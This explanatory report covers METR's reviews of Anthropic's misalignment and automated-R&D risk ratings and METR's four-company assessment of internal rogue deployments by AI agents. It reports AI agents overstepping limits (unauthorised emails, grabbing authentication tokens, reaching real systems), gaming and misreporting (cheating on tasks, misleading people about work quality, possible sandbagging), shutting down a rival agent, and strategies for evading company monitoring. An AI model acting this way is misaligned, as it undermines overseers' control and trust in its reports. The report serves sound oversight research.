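METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D was very low, but wrote, "we think the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". With only that evidence, METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR needed outside evidence to be confident that the risk was very low. It had its own evaluation results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also given METR confidential examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found meaningful but insufficient on their own.

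METR therefore confirmed Anthropic's rating but not the argument for it, and found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A headline that reported only the agreement or only the criticism would be accurate but misleading.

The months of public use came too late to support the February rating. Anthropic could not have waited for them before releasing the model, and a model used only internally would have no public use to learn from. A lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about most other fields, because a sudden acceleration would probably begin inside a developer, where outsiders might not notice it. METR's tests partly make up for this, because they measure what the model can do whether or not anyone reports it. Without outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, and it might have rated some of the issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied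 enough.

### Recommendations and corrections

METR recommended adding an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted more participants, neutral wording, and a description of each person's access to the model and how long they had it. In separate work on surveys, METR advised companies to measure how much more valuable people's work has become, because AI can greatly speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. It also suggested asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge this better than the people doing the work.

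Surveys might still reveal an acceleration late, so METR suggested tracking how efficiently algorithms use computing power and how much Anthropic spends on different inputs to AI research. METR calls these risk reduction recommendations, but they would all improve measurement, and would make a catastrophe less likely only if Anthropic acted on the results.

METR's updated review took account of two corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but these resolved few of its objections. Anthropic would disclose that one respondent had never directly answered, and would say that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. The second correction matters because a model that needs major improvements to replace a researcher is further from doing so than one that needs modest ones. Given these expected changes, METR removed one significant and one minor issue, and had no remaining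 complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Four significant and three minor issues remained, all about analytical rigour, and METR's verdict did not change. METR advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic had first written it.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either version but did not use it, and it requested no redactions. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information.

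## Anthropic's misalignment rating moves from very low to low

In less than a year, Anthropic published four ratings of the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions while doing important work, for example by skewing safety research or planting a flaw in software. It first called this sabotage risk and later "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The first three ratings were "very low" with a qualification, and the fourth, in the August 2026 Risk Report, was "low".

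| Published | Models assessed most closely | Rating | Some of Anthropic's reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible | Uncertain elicitation, and no agreement on a probability |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Rare unauthorised actions in order to finish a task |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A larger jump in ability, and errors in Anthropic's own processes |
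| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Hidden abilities and evaluation awareness might exceed Anthropic's estimates |

### The pilot report on Opus 4

Anthropic wrote the first document as practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that company policy would eventually require a full argument about misalignment for more capable models, and that nobody at Anthropic had ever completed one. They called it a risk report because it describes the existing level of risk and doesn't claim to meet a level set in advance.

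Anthropic (2025) concluded that Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave four reasons: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, it showed no consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models that Anthropic knew well, and the company had some monitoring and security, which it described as incomplete. Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these became much weaker.

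One test gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, to complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was bad at hiding complicated plans, but it was not highly confident that the test had drawn out the model's full abilities, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve the results.

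Anthropic also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. Its evidence was more reassuring about long plans, which give a model many chances to slip up, than about single harmful actions. It was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to hurt Anthropic, the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

In the pilot, Anthropic gave a rating and said it was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 lacked consistent dangerous goals. It gave no probability of catastrophe because it did not understand the routes to one well enough for its staff to agree on a number. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August and published the assessment on 28 October. The assessment also covered Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

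### METR's questions change an answer

METR had unusually good access for its first review. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR could also ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

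Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist like the one METR had sent OpenAI. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It conducted only one interview before publishing and found no substantial inconsistencies.

The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because such pressure makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent goals. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a company can sincerely confirm a mistaken assumption about its own training.

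METR agreed with the rating, but it only mostly agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning and that it lacked dangerous goals, which were two of Anthropic's three main claims. It thought Opus 4 might conceal a bad goal without needing to reason about it in writing. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out evaluation awareness as a problem for its alignment tests. A third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR did not think these issues changed the conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

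An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version. The lists are not directly comparable because METR added some issues between versions, but Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier ones. The public therefore saw a better argument than the one METR first received. METR considered the redactions small and reasonable. At its suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from other models.

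METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. Ten months later, preparing material for METR exposed a gap in one of Anthropic's searches.

### The same rating for Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. It again relied on its experience with earlier models and on its alignment assessment, but reported some misbehaviour. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Opus 4.6 had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital credentials) during internal use. Anthropic attributed this to the model trying to finish its task by any available means.

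For its second review, published in March, METR again received an unredacted version of the report and other materials. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found problems with the reasoning in multiple places and considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For both reasons, it thought other, similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

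The first two ratings therefore look identical although METR had more doubts about the argument for the second.

### Mythos Preview: more risk under the same label

In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, the company rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic estimates this risk from two things: how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action, and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. In simplified form,

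risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

In an invented example, an older model has a 2% chance of attempting something catastrophic and a 5% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the risk is 0.1%. A better-behaved but more capable successor might have a 1% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding, which doubles the risk to 0.2%. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, particularly at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic's staff trusted it to do more work on its own.

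Anthropic was mostly concerned with indirect harm. It gave priority to actions that could greatly raise the likelihood of a later disaster involving more powerful AI, for example by 50% or more. If that likelihood were 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%.

Some of the evidence for the rating was also weaker than before. Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It had used the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 when it tried to create misaligned models on purpose. It had screened its training exercises for flaws that might reward bad behaviour, but had not measured how well the screening worked and knew that it had missed some flawed exercises.

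Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that red-teaming of its monitoring during training had covered one key component, not the full system.

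METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes no review of the April document. It does list a March exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. This was useful evidence about one of the two factors in the rating, but it could not replace a review of the whole argument. METR therefore reviewed three of the four ratings but not the April one, which was the first in which Anthropic acknowledged an increase in risk.

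### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic raised its rating to "low" on 14 August, in a 186-page Risk Report covering the period up to 15 July. News accounts differ on the reason. Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributed the change mainly to how models behaved in extreme, controlled tests. In these tests, Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a rival when several agents competed in a shared workspace. ITmedia said cybersecurity results also influenced the rating, and that Anthropic was more worried about abilities its usual tests might not reveal. By another account, Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

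These explanations can all be true. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which is evidence about their behaviour that can raise the estimated risk. Learning about such an incident long afterwards is also evidence that the developer's monitoring misses things, which makes every other estimate less certain. Both the incidents and greater uncertainty probably contributed to the higher rating, but these accounts do not establish how much each mattered.

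How much the incidents should count towards a misalignment rating is debatable. Anthropic's April definition excluded "honest mistakes" but included unintended harm from misaligned actions. Testers had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress. Calvin says the company blamed the incidents on the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" and later walked the letter back. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. If the incidents were honest mistakes, they provide little evidence about the models' goals. But a well-aligned model might be expected to stop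 when it sees signs that its targets are real.

Anthropic's case in August was more elaborate than the earlier ones, with eight claims. One was that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that a model is very unlikely to have seriously bad tendencies across most situations without anyone having noticed. Anthropic supported this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a study of how it had trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. It judged that each of these alone made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

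Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they could fail separately. Suppose the probability of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each of the four lines of evidence alone would reduce it to 20%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.4%. If a model that was good at hiding its goals would produce the same reassuring evidence in all four cases, the probability stays at 20%. The strength of the combined evidence therefore depends heavily on another of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

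The first limitation Anthropic listed for its analysis was that this claim may be wrong. It also said that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that a model's abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These uncertainties about the evidence fit the view that the August rating partly reflects lower confidence. They are not enough to establish it, because Anthropic had also worried about hidden abilities and evaluation awareness in earlier documents.

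Anthropic was also less confident in its safeguards against this kind of misalignment. The company thought they were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive bad tendencies that nobody knew about. It included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which might catch errors in the reasoning but is not an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe.

### What one word leaves out

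Suppose a company calls a risk below 0.1% "very low" and one between 0.1% and 1% "low". (Anthropic has not defined these terms this way.) In one case, its assessors have strong evidence that the risk is about 0.3%. In another, they think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.05% and a 10% chance that they have missed something and it is 2.5%. The average is again about 0.3%, so the rating is "low" in both cases.

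The company should respond differently in each case. In the first, it can reduce the risk only by improving the model or its safeguards, and further tests would add little. In the second, it should investigate urgently, which would most likely return the rating to "very low" but could also reveal a risk about eight times as high as the published average. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell which situation the company is in.

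Later changes in the rating are also hard to interpret. If the investigation in the second case finds nothing wrong, the rating falls although the model is no safer. Readers may think the company made the model safer when it only learned more about it. Between February and April, Anthropic believed that the risk had risen but kept the rating at "very low". A chart of the rating words alone would show no change in April and a jump in August.

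There is still a case for the higher rating. When assessors cannot rule out a serious danger, the average risk is higher, as the example shows, and a company that kept the lower rating would be giving itself the benefit of the doubt. Readers who notice only the rating will err towards caution. But the pilot shows that a company can state its confidence in words beside the rating, even when its staff cannot agree on a probability.

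### What Anthropic had missed

Anthropic did not know at the time that some of the evidence behind its earlier ratings was incomplete. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. According to the post, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons when it disclosed the gap. The post is only a summary and is imprecise about another rating. It says automated R&D "stays" at low, although Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" in February.

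If the account is right, a rating can be too favourable even when the model was tested without error. Finding the gap would have required checking the classifier's coverage in actual use, because a capability test could not have revealed it. Outsiders who read only the published rating could not make that check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gives a fuller account of another omission. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from runs it thought could have had internet access, looking for cases in which models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs contained a fourth incident.

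Anthropic, not METR, found the missing transcripts, and only because it had to assemble the evidence for outside reviewers. Such a review can therefore improve a developer's knowledge of its own systems before the reviewers have read anything.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic, which rated that model's risk in February, nor METR, which agreed with the rating in March, mentioned it. The discovery does not contradict METR's remark about weeks of public use without a major incident, because that remark was about the released model. But both organisations were judging the model's behaviour from an incomplete record. Given the configuration error, it is hard to say whether the incident would have changed either verdict.

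Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first scan. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This scan provides much better evidence than the first, particularly because it covered many more kinds of run. But rediscovering four known incidents is a small test of the method. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in 20, and it would miss a fifth slightly more than half the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the scan, so they may have been easier to find than an unknown one. Because the filter looked for internet access, the scan provides little evidence about misbehaviour that never involved the internet.

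The disclosures create an awkward incentive, because a developer that searches widely for its mistakes and admits them may have to publish a worse rating than a rival that never looks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that some of the August disclosures were alarming but that the document had moderately improved his view overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His judgement assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst.

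### A lighter review in October

METR published its third review of this rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed no conclusions during publication review.

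METR reviewed two sections of the August report that autumn. In a heading, thezvi summarised its response as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. In October 2025 and in March, METR had also accepted the rating while criticising the argument.

But the reviewers had less access than METR had a year earlier, when it saw sample test data, asked for more evidence and conducted an interview. Brundage and colleagues placed that first review at level 1 of their scale. A review of a single internal document would probably fall below level 1, because the reviewers depend on the company for every fact. They are unlikely to discover a gap in a classifier or a set of transcripts missing from a search unless the company already knows about it and has written it down.

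Access was limited partly because Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. They expect different terms in future. Sixteen days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had examined extensive confidential data and agreed that the risk from automated research was low.

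## One assessment across four companies

The reviews of Anthropic's ratings all started from an argument that Anthropic had written. In February 2026, METR began an exercise in which it chose the question itself and put it to four companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements.

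METR asked whether AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that built them. By this it means a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

### Why METR assessed companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November set out the plan to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results into a judgement about the industry.

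One reason is that companies use their strongest models internally before release, and may never release some of them. Companies usually publish system cards at release, so until then outsiders may not know that a model exists, even though staff already give it work and access to the company's computers. METR had worried about this since at least January 2025, when it published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR called for developers to disclose how they manage the risks of non-public models, but accepted that they could not share everything, because transparency can conflict with security.

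A test of the model alone also leaves out the company's technical set-up. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that an agent's opportunity to do harm depends on how secure that set-up is.

Assessing companies also means that assessments don't have to follow product releases, and METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically. The disadvantage is that each assessment covers only a short period. METR published this one nine weeks after that period ended, and a company could have started using a much stronger model in the meantime.

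### From questionnaire to publication

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing. Much of this information came through a questionnaire.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk, explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) that every question on the questionnaire needed an obvious connection to misalignment risk, so METR had to plan its argument before it saw the evidence. METR could ask whether a model reasoned internally in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said their models did not, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The questionnaire could therefore check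 for dangers that METR already had in mind, but was unlikely to reveal one that nobody had thought of.

Lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. This may prevent careless statements, but an answer can still be an honest mistake, as Anthropic's first answer about its training was in 2025.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra recalls that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to more of its peers. Confidentiality therefore limited the analysis as well as what the public could read.

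The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response. This was a real improvement on METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when OpenAI had to approve the text. (In October, Anthropic agreed that a resident METR team could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.)

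In a redaction statement, METR says that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. METR decided what counted as important, and acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without triggering a warning. The statement still deserves some weight, because METR has shown that it will publish an unfavourable one. In the redaction statement for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

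### Small deployments, but not robust ones

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

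METR stated the two parts with different degrees of confidence. "Plausibly" means only that the evidence makes a small deployment a realistic possibility. METR did not qualify its claim that agents could not make such a deployment robust in the same way. All of the reassurance comes from that second claim, and METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months. Its executive summary gives no probability for either part.

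80,000 Hours soon dropped the qualifier "plausibly", telling its audience that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity. People who heard only that version would think METR had established more than it claimed.

The evidence for each part of the argument came from several places.

| Part of the argument | METR's own work | Information from the companies | What METR had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
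| Means: what agents could do | Benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents in their work | Whether weaknesses in tests would also stop an agent in a real company |
| Motive: whether agents might attempt harm | Cheating in METR's tests | Privately reported incidents, and the results of the companies' own experiments | Whether an agent that cheats on a task might also start a rogue deployment |
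| Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed | Tests of models without written reasoning, and a three-week exercise inside Anthropic | How the models worked, and how the company monitored them | Whether the company would notice a deployment and stop it |

METR's own tests contribute most to the assessment of the agents' means. When an agent could easily check its progress, it could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an opponent.

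METR's researcher inside Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is encouraging, but the test was small. If the models judged each strategy separately, guessing would give between 11 and 21 correct answers about 95% of the time. A model whose true accuracy was 60% would also score in that range in about four tests out of five. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could also produce this result.

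The evidence on motive is mixed. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deceived people, overstepped their instructions or both. Agents had cheated in 16% of the successful runs on the hardest tasks. On one very difficult programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent might start a rogue deployment for a similar reason, to finish a task using more computing power than its user had allowed.

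METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Secure AI Now argues that only a lack of capability separates cheating on a task from subverting oversight to stay autonomous. That seems too strong, because the two also have different aims. An agent that only wants to finish its task may have no reason to keep a secret deployment running afterwards, however capable it is.

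The absence of worse cases is also reassuring only to the extent that the companies' records are complete. Anthropic, for example, had not yet found the January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

METR depended most on the companies for evidence about opportunity. It found that monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and had weaknesses that an agent could exploit. It thought monitoring an agent's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies' information showed that their best models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR partially checked this with benchmarks that models completed without written reasoning.

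Only Anthropic had let a METR researcher attack its monitoring from the inside, in an exercise that an Anthropic employee had proposed separately from the risk assessment. The finding about opportunity therefore rests on much more direct evidence at Anthropic than at the other three companies. The detailed list of problems at Anthropic does not show that its monitoring was worse than theirs.

### The cost of good relations

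METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. It contested redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Any careful editor might cut a weak and marginal claim, but the concern is that METR had an extra reason to cut unflattering ones. If an evaluator leaves out ten such claims, each with a 30% chance of being true, it omits three valid criticisms on average, although each cut was reasonable. If it also keeps equally weak claims that flatter the companies, the published account becomes too favourable, even if every sentence in it is true.

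METR's dependence on AI companies for access is a bigger concern than its funding. It refuses even donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures. It published a finding that none of the four companies would have welcomed, which is evidence against serious capture. A harsh verdict on a single company would have been stronger evidence, because a finding about all four doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

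### What pooled findings gain and lose

METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and companies could have METR redact or anonymize their non-public information. Some answers are still attributed, such as Google's report that its staff used AI assistance in almost all work that involved writing code. A company has little reason to hide an answer like that compared with one about a failure in its monitoring.

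Anonymity makes it easier for a company to admit a weakness, because an admission in a pooled report is less likely to end up in a rival's sales pitch or a headline about the company. METR says the exercise gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. Pooling probably helped, but METR had also negotiated better terms. Nobody can tell how much each contributed.

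The drawback of reporting only combined results is that each company becomes less accountable. Suppose three companies would each detect 95% of small rogue deployments within a day, and the fourth would detect 40%. The average is about 81%. An evaluator could accurately report that detection is good overall but uneven, and nobody outside would know which company to press for improvements. Customers could not avoid the fourth company, and a regulator would not know where to inspect first. The three better companies would get no credit. The fourth would learn of its weakness from its private report, but would face little outside pressure to fix it.

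Pooling also makes a reassuring conclusion harder to support, because it has to be true of every company. If METR were 97% sure about each company that its agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, it would be only about 89% sure about all four (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), assuming its errors were independent. But METR's main reason was that agents in general lacked strategic judgement and stealth, so it would probably be right or wrong about all four together, and its overall confidence would be closer to 97%. The 89% figure would be a better guide for a conclusion that relied on each company's own security.

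Readers also find it harder to check the evaluator. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but not to judge difficult scientific questions correctly. She acknowledged that evaluators will always have to work around some redactions. She also wrote that companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which are often too vague for them to copy that work. A pooled report that hides which monitoring system worked well, and why, cannot help the other companies adopt it.

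### Leaving without a trace

Four companies completed the exercise. Until a company approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part. This offer made sense for a pilot with no precedent, because companies could join without knowing how it would turn out.

The option to withdraw can still bias the result. Imagine that 20 companies begin an assessment, six have serious problems, and three of those six withdraw. The evaluator then reports serious problems at three of 17 companies, or 18%, when the true figure is 30%. If the evaluator disclosed that three had left, readers could work out that between three and six of the 20 have such problems. But in an industry with few leading developers, even the number of withdrawals could reveal who had left.

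METR has published nothing indicating that any company withdrew from this exercise, but readers cannot rule it out. METR lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the report, among the partners with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may have taken part in a separate pilot, and METR does not suggest otherwise. A public list of every company that started the exercise would show whether any withdrew.

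The option to leave may also matter when no company uses it. A company that can still leave has a strong position in disputes over redactions, because an evaluator that refuses them could lose all of its evidence from that company. This may partly explain why METR contested so few redactions. Secure AI Now attributes the silent exit and the companies' redaction rights to the exercise being voluntary, and wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory.

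### No second round by early December

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on several companies seems to have appeared by 4 December. On 23 November, METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* listed only two past exercises, the four-company assessment and one from August to October that covered Anthropic alone. Kinniment and colleagues published a study on 20 November, but it tested public models and was not the planned repeat.

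METR now proposes to work with individual developers on narrower questions. It would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. This could go deeper than a questionnaire, but would cover the industry only if enough developers agreed to it. METR lists no later assessment of Google or Meta, so the most recent one for those companies still describes the agents they were using in March.

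## Eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's research data

METR began an investigation inside Anthropic on 12 August 2026. Two days later, Anthropic published its own view of the same subject in its August Risk Report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed.

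Anthropic was also less sure of this rating than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, as rud.is noted, so it could no longer use them to show what its models could not do. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the Risk Report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic also put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

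### What METR asked and what it saw

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop further acceleration. In its review of the February rating, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration short of full automation, and the new investigation tried to measure one.

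Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks from the tests. METR also saw how efficiently the company's algorithms had used computing power over the years, how much computing power went into each area of training, how many people worked there, and which advances Anthropic credited to which staff. It read internal surveys and forecasts for a future model, and interviewed about 15 key employees. A year earlier, METR had conducted one interview before publishing its first review of an Anthropic risk report.

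The interviews had a fixed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring this acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. An outsider could hardly interpret so much internal data without such help, but METR could easily have adopted any mistaken assumption the two researchers shared.

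Interviews on this scale and records of computing power belong to a level 2 audit under the AI Assurance Levels. METR was answering a much narrower question than such an audit would, so its work provides little evidence about, for example, Anthropic's security.

### About twice the earlier pace

In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. If the estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier pace. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be anywhere from a year and a half to nearly three years of progress.

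METR's second estimate relied more on its own judgement. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. News coverage often confused these estimates with two others, on the role of AI and on staff productivity, which measure different things.

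| What the figure measures | Figure | METR's view of its reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration that comes from using AI | About 80% | Very uncertain |
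| How much more productive staff say AI makes them | About 12 times | Very weak evidence |

The judgement has a wider range than the benchmark estimate because the index may not measure what matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's reasons why 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at vaguer work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace is 1.3 times its pace in those years, the current pace is only about 1.5 times normal, and a third of the apparent gain is a return to normal.

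The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's team had some disagreements. Most of those who worked on the project settled on an estimate of about two. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. This makes the finding slightly more credible, since the investigators were not hoping to confirm an existing belief with ambiguous data. thezvi, who had expected the result, was surprised that METR had not.

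### What the unreleased models added

Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have doubted that progress was still accelerating. As thezvi explains, the public scores also fit one big jump with Claude Mythos and improvement at the old rate otherwise.

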